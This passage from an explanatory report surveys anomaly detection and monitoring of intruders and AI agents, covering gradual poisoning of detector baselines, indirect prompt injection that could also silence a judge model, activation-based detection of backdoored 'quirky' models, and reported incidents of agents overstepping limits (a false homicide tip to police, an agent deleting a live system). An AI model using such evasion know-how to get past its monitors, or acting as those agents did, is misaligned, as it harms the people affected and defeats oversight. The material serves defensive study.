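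Attackers have fewer ways to avoid detection when the harm itself has to show up in the records. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues write that it is difficult to cause significant physical damage in an industrial plant while evading a neural-network detector. For example, an attacker can't make a tank overflow without raising the water level. This protection depends on accurate sensor data, so it fails if the attacker replays old normal readings, as in Blakely's tests.

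Needing to know the baseline hinders an intruder less than it seems to. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) assumes that the attacker knows all the training data, because someone who can watch the traffic on its way to a server sees roughly what the detector learned from. Similarly, an intruder who has spent months inside a network can study how its administrators behave.

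### How a detector learns to accept an attack

The thief's 300 years also depend on a fixed baseline. A detector that keeps learning has to accept some new behaviour as normal, and the thief can supply that behaviour.

An intruder can raise the baseline by adding new events, without changing any stored records. In the previous section's example, the running mean starts at 100 events a day, each new day has a weight of 0.1, and the detector raises an alarm when a day's total is more than 40 above the mean. An intruder who keeps every day's total at 40 above the current mean raises no alarms and pulls the mean up by 4 a day. After 25 days, the mean is 200 and the detector accepts 240 events a day.

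Kloft and Laskov worked out how much activity such an attack needs. In the detector they studied, each event is a point in space, and the baseline is the average of past points. An event counts as normal if it lies within a fixed radius of that average. The attacker's best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the normal region, on the side nearest the attack. If the detector uses a running mean in which each new event has a weight of 1/*n*, and the attacker supplies all the new events, then after *i* events the baseline has moved

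*i* / *n* radii.

If the detector instead averages everything it has ever seen, starting with *n* harmless events, the baseline moves at most

ln(1 + *i* / *n*) radii.

For *n* = 1,000, these formulas give the following numbers of malicious events.

| Distance the baseline has to move | Events needed with a running mean | Events needed if the detector keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
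| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |

The first row is the realistic case, so keeping every record is less protective than it looks from the other rows. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of attack on a web server, and all of them lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the normal region. At that distance, old records protect the detector mainly through their number. Once it has a million of them, an attacker needs about 197,000 events to cause the same shift, but the detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes.

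An attacker rarely supplies all the new events, and genuine activity pulls the baseline back. If the attacker supplies a share *v* of them, the expected shift never exceeds

*v* / (1 − *v*) radii,

however long the attack lasts. A 5% share can therefore move the baseline by only about 0.05 radii. For the 20 web attacks, the necessary share was between about 5% and 15%. The prediction for one of them was 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack succeeded with a share of 16% and failed with 14%.

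Narrow baselines make imitation harder, but they are easier to poison because an attacker needs to add less activity. Supplying 15% of a busy website's traffic is hard to do and hard to hide, whereas 15% of a single user's activity is very little. The accountant logs in about 30 times a week, so a thief with her password would need only five or six extra logins to reach that share.

### Measured effects on a network detector

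Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning on a detector that monitors whole networks (*Antidote*, 2009). The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few main patterns in which traffic on different links rises and falls together, then flags traffic that these patterns don't explain. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives detailed results for 2004 traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs.

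In the main experiment, the attacker added traffic along one route during the week the detector learned from, so that large swings there would seem normal. A week later, the attacker flooded the same route. Without the earlier extra traffic, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the extra traffic increased the average load on the links by 10%, it missed 28%, even though the attacker could observe only one link. An attacker who could see the whole network evaded it 38% of the time. With 20% extra traffic, the detector was little better than guessing.

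The researchers then built a robust version that measures spread by the median absolute deviation and sets its threshold with medians. At any level of extra traffic, attackers evaded it about half as often as the original. It did slightly worse than the original on clean data, but better once the extra traffic reached 5%. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, call the robust version resilient to poisoning. But if the share of undetected floods falls by half from 28%, about one flood in seven still goes undetected. The best-informed attack was designed to defeat the original detector, so one designed for the robust version might succeed more often.

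Patient attackers did better against the original detector. In an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein and colleagues reported a 50% chance of evasion after traffic had grown by 5% a week for three weeks. Nelson tested several growth rates on a detector that discarded the traffic it had flagged each week and retrained on the rest. It rejected much of the extra traffic only in the first weeks of the fastest schedule, 15% a week. After that, the detector was too badly poisoned to do so.

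Nelson ran this test on simulated traffic with no drift because the detector often performed poorly on the real six-month records even without an attacker. A real network could be harder to defend than the simulated one, since legitimate traffic growth would help hide the attacker.

Later research extended this work to other methods. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of records an attacker would have to plant to defeat each of several detectors, including the local outlier factor. A team can use these estimates to compare detectors before choosing one. Kravchik and colleagues argue that attackers have a reason to poison an industrial plant's detector first, because it is hard to do damage while evading it.

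### Defences and their costs

One defence is to keep an old copy of the baseline and compare the current one with it. In the running-mean example, no single day looks odd, but after 25 days the mean is twice the value in the copy. The comparison also shows every legitimate change, and someone has to explain each one. It can't reveal an intruder who was already active when the team made the copy. The old records also need protection, and CISA recommends sending logs to a separate central store where intruders can't alter or erase them.

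A team can also limit how fast the baseline moves, which slows the intruder but prolongs false alarms when legitimate activity rises. If the running mean may rise by at most 1 event a day, the intruder needs 100 days instead of 25 to double it. With the same limit, when legitimate activity jumps from 100 to 200 events a day, the false alarms last 60 days instead of nine.

One defence, which follows from Kloft and Laskov's formula, is to cap each source's share of the training data. A 5% cap would, on average, have kept the baseline from reaching any of their 20 web attacks. However, an attacker with several accounts or addresses can evade the cap, and the baseline will under-represent legitimate heavy users. Kloft and Laskov's longer *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) adds a limit on false alarms. Shifting the baseline towards an attack leaves some harmless traffic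 outside it, so a rise in false alarms can be a sign of poisoning. Halting training at that point limits how far the attacker can shift the baseline. But a software update causes the same rise, and the detector then stops learning just when it needs to adapt.

Robust statistics need no extra staff time, but they fail once malicious records outnumber harmless ones. Rubinstein and colleagues' results show that a patient or well-informed attacker may not need a majority. Another option is to clean the training data. Paracha (2026) combined this with a form of training on manipulated examples and kept accuracy above 90% under three poisoning attacks. However, the protected models were classifiers, which train on labelled records. A baseline of normal activity usually has no labels, so a suspicious record can't be identified by a conflict with its label.

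Human review of what a detector is about to learn takes time, and reviewing one day's changes does little to stop slow poisoning, because the attacker deliberately keeps each day's change small. Reviewers need to see the total change over months. Letting the detector filter its own training data does not replace human review, as Nelson's weekly retraining showed.

*Decoys* avoid most of the problem because they need almost no baseline. A decoy is an account, file or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Suppose a company suffers four intrusions a year, each intruder has a 30% chance of trying a decoy account, and employees try it by mistake twice a year. The decoy raises an average of 1.2 real alarms and 2 false ones a year, so 38% of its alarms are real. At Axelsson's site, only 2% of alarms were real for a detector that flagged one harmless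 event in 1,000. Slow poisoning doesn't work on a decoy because it has no running mean to shift.

However, this decoy misses 70% of intruders. Five decoys would catch 83% of them if they worked independently, with ten false alarms a year, but an intruder who recognises one decoy may recognise them all. Somebody also has to keep the decoys convincing and exempt the backup programs and security scanners that touch every file or machine. An intruder who controls an exempt scanner can then touch the decoys without raising an alarm. A thief who opens only the files the accountant opens every day will never touch a decoy.

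## Can a baseline be built for AI agents?

Suppose the accountant asks an AI agent to match last month's invoices with payments. The agent logs in with her permissions, searches her email, opens 400 files in two minutes and writes a summary. This looks like theft compared with her baseline, although the agent did what she asked. Her employer needs a separate baseline for the agent, which is possible only if the agent behaves regularly enough.

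### What a team can record about an agent

An agent consists of a language model and the tools it can call, such as "search email" or "pay invoice". Its trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, much like the system call traces that Forrest and colleagues collected from Unix programs. Each call also has arguments, which the model fills in. An analyst can learn far more from "pay invoice" with a supplier and an amount than from the system call "write".

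*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need to know after an attack on an agent. The list includes the agent's messages, its written reasoning, the data it read and wrote, and any changes to its memory. It also covers which tools the agent could have used, which it did use, and whose identity it used for each call. A team can build a baseline from the same records. It can also count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as a rough measure of how much work a task took.

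Some of these records may be unavailable, because a company that buys an agent may not be able to see its instructions or its reasoning. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a detector that uses only the order, inputs and outputs of the calls that pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools. Other records have too little detail. The log of an agent that uses a web browser may record only that it clicked on a certain part of the page, so someone has to work out that this was the "approve" button.

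### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to pin down

The accountant's agent may match invoices on Monday and draft a letter to the tax office on Tuesday, using almost none of the same tool calls. It also chooses steps that nobody specified. Pogorelec points out that an agent may use a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. To judge whether that use was normal, a security team may need to know what the task was and whose permissions the agent had. The same request can also produce different steps on different days, because a language model's output can vary.

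Some agents don't exist long enough to have a history. In a survey that Pogorelec reports on, a software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see the network traffic from such an agent but struggle to tell which agent produced it. The agent is gone long before a two-week learning period could end, so the baseline has to describe a type of agent or task instead of an individual agent.

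Records can also go out of date as soon as the software changes. When Yu and colleagues moved a detector to another version of WordPress, it raised about 18 times as many false alarms for each real one. Replacing the language model inside an agent, or adding one line to its instructions such as "always check totals twice", could change its behaviour at least as much. A company that makes such a change every two months, and needs a month of new records each time, has a current baseline for only half the year.

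A narrow agent may nevertheless be more regular than any employee. One agent built by Liu and colleagues directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses another tool to get recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each of them. A task takes fewer than five tool calls on average. Unlike an employee's behaviour, the agent's does not vary because of holidays, promotions, bad days or curiosity about a new program.

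The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to how narrow it is. The clinic agent has 18 checklist tools, one for each department, but a coding agent with a single tool for running commands can do almost anything a computer can.

### Learning from past traces

Liu and colleagues' detector, TraceAegis, uses harmless traces to learn the order in which an agent calls its tools, and sorts the tools into levels. At the clinic, the keyword tool is on the first level, the recommendation tool on the second and the 18 checklist tools on the third. The checklist tools share a level because the agent uses them in any order. The detector then cuts each trace into short units, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics checklist".

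Splitting the traces into units greatly reduces the data needed. If each patient went to three departments, the agent could fetch the checklists in 18 × 17 × 16 = 4,896 different sequences, and 1,000 recorded traces would miss at least 3,896 of them. But there are only 18 different units. By the earlier bound of *K*/(2.72*n*), after 1,000 recorded units the chance that the next harmless unit is new is at most 0.7%.

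Next, a language model summarises when each unit occurs. If patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule is that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace raises an alarm if it contains an unknown unit, or if the language model classifies the circumstances as inconsistent with the rule. The detector can therefore flag a trace in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though the tool calls came in a familiar order.

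*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single detector for many kinds of agent and task. It represents each task as a graph of steps, with links that show which step came next, which agent delegated to which, and where data went. One neural network summarises the steps, and another summarises how they were connected. In training, the networks learn to place a harmless task close to a harmless variation of it, such as one with two independent steps swapped, and far from a slightly damaged version, such as one in which an agent acts outside its role. The program generates the damaged versions itself, so it needs no records of real attacks.

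Skynet then sorts the harmless tasks into 150 clusters and scores a new task by its distance from the nearest cluster. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 clusters with one, the detection rate fell from 95% to 66%. Agents in their data evidently had many normal patterns, and a single average did not describe any of them very well.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a separate baseline for each goal, as part of a larger system for controlling agents that they developed at the bank Barclays. An agent that normally answers billing questions would get a different baseline when someone asks it to prepare a report. To compare recent behaviour with the baseline, MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

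divergence = ½ Σ *p* × log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* × log₂(*q* / *m*),

where *p* is the share of each kind of event in the baseline, *q* is its share in recent records, and *m* is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of records have no kind of event in common. Suppose 80% of an agent's calls are normally database searches and 20% are emails. If the split changes to half and half, the divergence is about 0.07.

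Small samples can produce figures like this by chance. If an agent uses 20 kinds of call equally often and its behaviour hasn't changed, sessions of 50 calls will diverge from a perfectly accurate baseline by about 0.09 on average. With 500 calls, the average falls to about 0.007. The measure therefore suits agents that run for a long time and is of little use for one that makes only a dozen calls.

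For agents without a history, Wang and colleagues suggest borrowing the baseline of agents with similar goals, starting with cautious thresholds, and using general anomaly detection until there are enough records. Security teams use much the same methods for new employees, with the same drawback that a borrowed baseline permits whatever the peer group does. MI9 also has to detect when an agent's goal has changed. An agent that a hacker controls could declare a new one, so MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the change.

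### How much the test results show

| Detector | Harmless records for the baseline | Test data | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | Up to 1,000 traces | Invented requests to a simulated clinic | 96% | 3% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | Up to 1,000 traces | Invented requests to a simulated company | 93% | 7% |
| Skynet | 4,494 traces | Public collections of agent traces | 89% | 0.9% |
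| MI9 | None reported | Scenarios and logs written by language models | 99.8% | No comparable figure |

The table shows TraceAegis's results with the language model DeepSeek-V3. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, it flagged about 36% of the clinic's harmless traces, because the model that checks the rules also has to recognise when two descriptions of a symptom mean the same thing. Even at the 3% rate, a clinic with 1,000 harmless requests a day would get about 33 false alarms daily.

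Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's working agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The company's testers hid instructions in a file the agent would read. In one attack, the instructions made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 traces altered in this way. This test is more realistic than the one with an invented clinic, but Liu and colleagues gave no false alarm rate for it, and the agent followed a fixed series of five stages.

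In the same case, if a single trace in the baseline had contained the report before the check, TraceAegis could have treated the two steps as interchangeable and accepted the attack's reordering. New records can add interchangeable pairs but never remove them, so the error would last until somebody rebuilt the baseline.

Skynet raised false alarms on 5 of 562 harmless traces, a rate of 0.9%, but its long-run rate could be as high as about 2%. Even at 0.9%, if one task in 1,000 went wrong, only about 9% of the alarms would be real. A more serious problem is that the harmless traces, in both training and testing, came from a single collection of agents doing household tasks, science experiments and shopping in simulated environments, while the anomalies came from three other collections. Skynet may have partly learned to recognise the collection, just as detectors in the DARPA tests could recognise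 the machine that had generated the attacks.

The other detectors' results strengthen that suspicion. On two of the three collections, a detector called Guardian caught every anomaly with one false alarm, and a general-purpose graph detector caught about 99%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the anomalies there involve obvious changes in coordination. They may be right, but differences in how the collections were recorded would also make the anomalies easy to catch. On the third and most varied collection, Guardian caught 18% and TraceAegis 35%, compared with 83% for Skynet.

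Skynet did worst on *indirect prompt injections*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. It caught only 74% of these attacks, which matter most for a working agent, but all 25 cases in which a malicious tool ran. Zhang and colleagues note that traces of these injections look most like harmless ones. A hijacked agent still uses its own tools and permissions, like an intruder who lives off the land.

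MI9's 99.8% is the weakest evidence of the three. Google's Gemini models wrote the 1,033 scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack, then wrote the logs and scored the results. Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.012%, but they divide false alarms by detections, so the figure can't be compared with the rates in the table. The test also covered the whole system, including its written rules, and therefore doesn't measure how well the baselines worked on their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live use.

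None of these tests included harmless tasks of a kind missing from the baseline. A company will see such tasks when an employee finds a new use for an agent. Zhang and colleagues could have trained Skynet on household tasks and shopping, then counted how many harmless science experiments it flagged. Without such a test, the false alarm rates apply only to agents that keep doing the kinds of tasks in the baseline.

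### A language model as judge

In September 2026, Google was offering selected customers a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a detector for the platform it sells to companies for running agents. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that a quick statistical check scans all sessions and passes the unusual ones to a language model, which examines them in depth. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also describes a third layer, which analyses individual tool calls. Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation in plain language and recommended actions.

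Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that looks up items in a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails, and no explicit policy forbids the calls. The number of calls is unusual, but statistics can't show whether the user was doing a stocktake or copying the catalogue for a competitor. A language model can check the conversation for clues to the user's purpose.

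The judge relies more on written expectations than on past records. One of Google's categories is the "rogue agent", which abandons its declared role or departs from its instructions. A judge can check for this in an agent's first session, which no learned baseline could do. Google also plans to let customers describe anomalies in ordinary language, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. This resembles Ko's specification-based detection, except that a language model interprets the rules, so nobody has to write them in code.

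In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 missed 22% of the abnormal traces at the clinic and 24% at the simulated company when it had no baseline. When it used the rules that TraceAegis had learned from past traces, it missed 4% and 7%. False alarms fell from 5% to 3% at the clinic but rose from 4% to 7% at the company. A judge's performance depends on the information it has about the agent's job, and past traces are an easy way to supply details that nobody has written down.

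Google's judge also depends on statistics because it receives only what the first, statistical check flags. A hijacked agent that sends one confidential file to one wrong address, in an otherwise routine session, could pass that check and never reach the language model. Google's overview doesn't state how long the first check needs to learn, or how often either stage is wrong.

Attackers can also target the judge, since it reads text they may have written. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents used to analyse incidents have their own weaknesses. A web page that causes one language model to misuse a tool might also contain a sentence that stops the judge from flagging the misuse.

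Both of Google's later layers detect problems only after the agent has acted, because the service analyses copies of the logs to avoid slowing the agent down. A payment may therefore have gone through before anyone learns it was suspicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check for the company's tests of its own models. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is possible because Anthropic has specified the behaviour it wants to stop. A detector that blocked anything unusual would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

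The security company Sophos (2026) argues that reasoning models speed up the investigation of known attack patterns but don't replace behavioural detection, because finding one threat among billions of events requires baselines specific to each environment. Sophos has an interest in this conclusion because it sells detection services, but cost also supports it. Having a language model read every session in depth would be expensive, which is why Google put a statistical filter in front of the model.

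### What security staff report

In the survey that Pogorelec reported in November 2026, over 81% of security professionals said their organisations relied on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree. Yet nearly half rated their organisations not at all effective at building and maintaining baselines for AI agents. About two in five rated them very or extremely effective, and few gave ratings in between.

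The survey's sponsor, Abnormal AI, sells such products and calls itself "the leader in behavioral AI security" in the announcement of its *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026). A finding that respondents rely heavily on a method and have difficulty with its newest use is good for the company's sales. The answers are also opinions that nobody checked against detection rates.

Part of the split may reflect which organisations have started building baselines for agents. About 76% of respondents said that their organisations kept baselines for user logins, but only about half kept them for AI agents. The type of agent probably matters too, since a team whose agents follow a fixed workflow has an easier job than one whose staff use general-purpose assistants. Yet about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people. Those accounts include services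 that run the same backup every night, so respondents' confidence may have little to do with agents.

In *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists for the research organisation Arcadia Impact about how to detect AI systems that escape human control. An AI safety researcher argued that defining the limits of normal behaviour and flagging whatever falls outside them is the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. A security engineer, however, recalled years of trying to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that". In the engineer's experience, hand-written signatures for known threats had worked better.

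The two statements are compatible. The engineer was describing a record on known threats, which signatures can match. The researcher was asking what to do before anyone has seen an example, and "best available" is a modest claim when there is no alternative. The researcher also conceded that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity.

The weight each view deserves depends on how many examples exist. When Bollinger and colleagues wrote, they knew of no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control. Pustozerova and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and got into outside systems without permission. Once a company has seen an agent do this, it can specify what to look for, as Anthropic did with its classifier. That favours the engineer's approach for detecting repeats of the same behaviour and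 the researcher's for detecting behaviour no one has seen before.

The three specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues asked about behavioural signs all doubted that timing would be reliable, because an agent could work office hours and pause like a person. They had more confidence in the results of an agent's work, especially when it did far more than the task required. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A baseline of how much such agents normally delete would probably have flagged the deletion. A rule requiring a person to approve any deletion of a live system would probably have flagged it too, and could have prevented it.

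### Testing the idea on a false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report of 9 October. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators.

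Suppose Anthropic ran this test on 10,000 pages and the model submitted 2,000 forms, 20 of them to the police, courts or other public bodies. These figures are invented, but we can use them to compare what a team might monitor and whether a baseline would have detected the behaviour.

| What raises an alarm | Would the tip raise one? | Harmless runs flagged | Time to check them, at five minutes each |
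|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar order of tool calls | No | Few | Little |
| A website missing from past records | Yes | About 10,000 | 833 hours |
| Any submitted form | Yes | About 2,000 | 167 hours |
| A form submitted to a public body | Yes | About 20 | Under 2 hours |
| A language model's objection to the text, with a 5% false alarm rate | Probably | About 100 | About 8 hours |

The order of the calls would have been useless because opening a page, filling in a form and pressing "submit" was ordinary behaviour in this test. A list of familiar websites also fails, because nearly every site is new when pages are selected at random.

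Flagging forms sent to public bodies seems efficient, but choosing that category takes hindsight. A detector trained on past runs would learn only that such submissions were rare. If 50 kinds of website were equally rare, including hospitals, charities and crisis lines, it would flag all of them, raising alarms on 1,000 submissions, half of the total. The traces don't show that a false message to the police matters more than one to a furniture shop, so someone has to decide that.

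A language model that compared the tip with the page could have detected the missing description without past records. But agents normally invent names and enquiries when they test forms. To keep false alarms near 5%, the model would need guidance on which inventions are acceptable, and Anthropic's instructions hadn't covered that.

According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay unacceptable. Reviewing about 100 flagged runs soon after the test could have reduced the delay to days, but only a check before submission would have stopped the message. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This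 prevents another false tip during those tests but makes them less realistic.

The same report described an easier case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The expected behaviour was clear, so a simple rule that blocked the final click could have prevented the submissions with hardly any false alarms and without any traces of past behaviour.

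## Can a model's internal activity serve as the baseline?

An AI model's text and tool calls can look ordinary even when something has gone wrong internally. Suppose the accountant's agent reports that all of last month's invoices match payments. It may have checked each invoice against a payment, or one supplier's name may have triggered a hidden rule to approve anything from that supplier. The trace and the answer could be identical, but the model's internal calculations would probably differ.

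A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, produces 4,096 activations per token at the end of each layer.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging outputs that a model produces in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in 2022, in joint work with Mark Xu. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the reference data, the cameras always show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, the model still predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but for a different reason.

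Whether a request counts as anomalous therefore depends on how the model handles it, not on how unusual the request is. Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that gives honest answers during training, because people might check them, and deceptive answers later.

ARC's plan requires a formal explanation of why a model produces its usual outputs, and in 2022 ARC did not yet know how to define or find one. Other researchers have instead tested a simpler method that compares a model's activations with its activations on normal inputs.

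### From activations to an anomaly score

The team collects a *trusted reference set*, inputs on which it believes the model behaved well. It runs the model on these inputs, records the activations (often from one layer at the last token), and fits a simple statistical description to them. It then scores each new input by how far its activations are from that description. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a vendor's online service usually can't do it.

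The simplest description is the *centroid*, the average of each activation over the reference set. For two activations with averages *c*₁ and *c*₂, a new input's distance from the centroid is

√((*x*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *c*₂)²).

This ignores how the activations vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes that into account:

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Here *x* is the list of new activations, *μ* is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. For two activations with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*, the formula becomes

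√((*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)).

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so the two activations nearly always rise and fall together.

| New input's activations | Distance from the centroid | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 and −2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

Each activation is an unremarkable two standard deviations from its average. But the second input breaks the usual pattern, and only the Mahalanobis distance detects this.

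The drawback is the amount of data required. With 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, and the formula can't be used with fewer than 4,097 reference inputs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a common fix, which adds a small constant to every variance. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next and ignores correlations between them. It needs far less data, but it would give both inputs in the table the same score.

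Even a baseline built from 10,000 reference inputs can have a large error. If the activations are normally distributed and the team doesn't correct for this error, a new harmless input will have a squared Mahalanobis distance about 69% higher, on average, than the reference inputs. A threshold based on the reference inputs' own scores would then flag nearly every new harmless input.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

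In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained each of two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names. They also trained it to use a faulty rule, which sometimes gave the right answer, when the prompt contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

The reference set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and twelve other names of each kind. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

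The Mahalanobis detector scored a randomly chosen Bob case above a randomly chosen Alice case 82% of the time for Mistral 7B and 74% for Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average for all the detectors tested, followed by the best result.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96%, best 98% | 97%, best 100% |
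| Addition | 86%, best 100% | 93%, best 100% |
| Populations of cities | 91%, best 99% | 49%, best 58% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49%, best 76% | 53%, best 74% |

A team without examples of the fault can't tell in advance which detector or layer will work, so the best results are only known in hindsight. Llama's poor results on populations and sentiment are the most worrying, because the model had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. It had not learned to do so on three other tasks with poor results, so detectors had little to detect.

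Johnston and Belrose work at EleutherAI, a research organisation that also published progress reports on the project. The *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that new methods, which estimated how much each internal part of a model affected its answer, did not consistently beat detectors that used only activations. After the poor results on Llama, *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

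Using several detectors would not have helped much, because the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor did well and badly in almost the same cases. The correlation between their results was 0.97.

An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis detector's results for Mistral got worse or stayed about the same on every task but one.

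The detectors' performance depended most on how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of name. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the Alice and Bob centroids by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simplified case helps explain these figures. Suppose a model has 4,096 uncorrelated activations with equal variance. At a ratio of 0.01, the two groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the line between their centroids, so a detector that measured only along this line could separate them almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance also includes chance variation in the other 4,095 directions, which mostly hides the difference. A detector using this distance would score a Bob case above an Alice case only about 63% of the time. At a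 ratio of 0.1, it would do so more than 99% of the time.

### Groups of agents

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, had more success with a simpler detector, AcMAS. They tested it on groups of agents that exchange messages, some of which had received false information or malicious instructions through their prompts, tools or memories. AcMAS takes the last layer's activations at the end of each response and scales them so that only their direction matters. It averages these for harmless responses to get a centroid, then scores a new response as

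1 − cosine of the angle between its activations and the centroid.

The default threshold of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. Across five kinds of test, AcMAS had F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95 and flagged 4% to 7% of harmless responses. A rival detector that analysed the network of messages scored 0.69 to 0.74 when the agents worked in rounds, and 0.41 to 0.46 when each worked at its own pace.

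AcMAS needed only about 50 harmless traces to get close to its best results, but its threshold came from labelled examples of attacks. In a group of 80 harmless agents, a 5% false alarm rate would mean an average of four false alarms per round.

When agents work in rounds, AcMAS can update its baseline after each one:

new centroid = 0.7 × old centroid + 0.3 × average for agents judged normal in the last round.

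After seven rounds, the original reference set has only about 8% of the weight in the centroid. Without the updates, the F1 score in one test fell from 0.95 to 0.87. But the updates also include any compromised agent that the detector misses, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who shift activations gradually remain an open problem. When agents work at their own pace, AcMAS keeps the centroid fixed.

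### Harmless inputs of a new kind

Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents' work changes. They built a centroid from 100 harmless traces of agents answering common-sense questions, then moved AcMAS to two other datasets. Each time, they gradually added harmless traces from the new dataset to the original traces.

| New traces added to the 100 old ones | Harmless responses flagged, tool-use dataset | Harmless responses flagged, memory dataset |
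|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first AcMAS flagged every harmless response. Adding 100 tool-use traces made no difference because the centroid then averaged two very different kinds of work. Replacing the centroid with a new one takes only 50 to 100 traces, but someone has to notice that the work has changed. Xu and colleagues chose the two datasets whose centroids were furthest from the original, so a smaller change should cause fewer false alarms.

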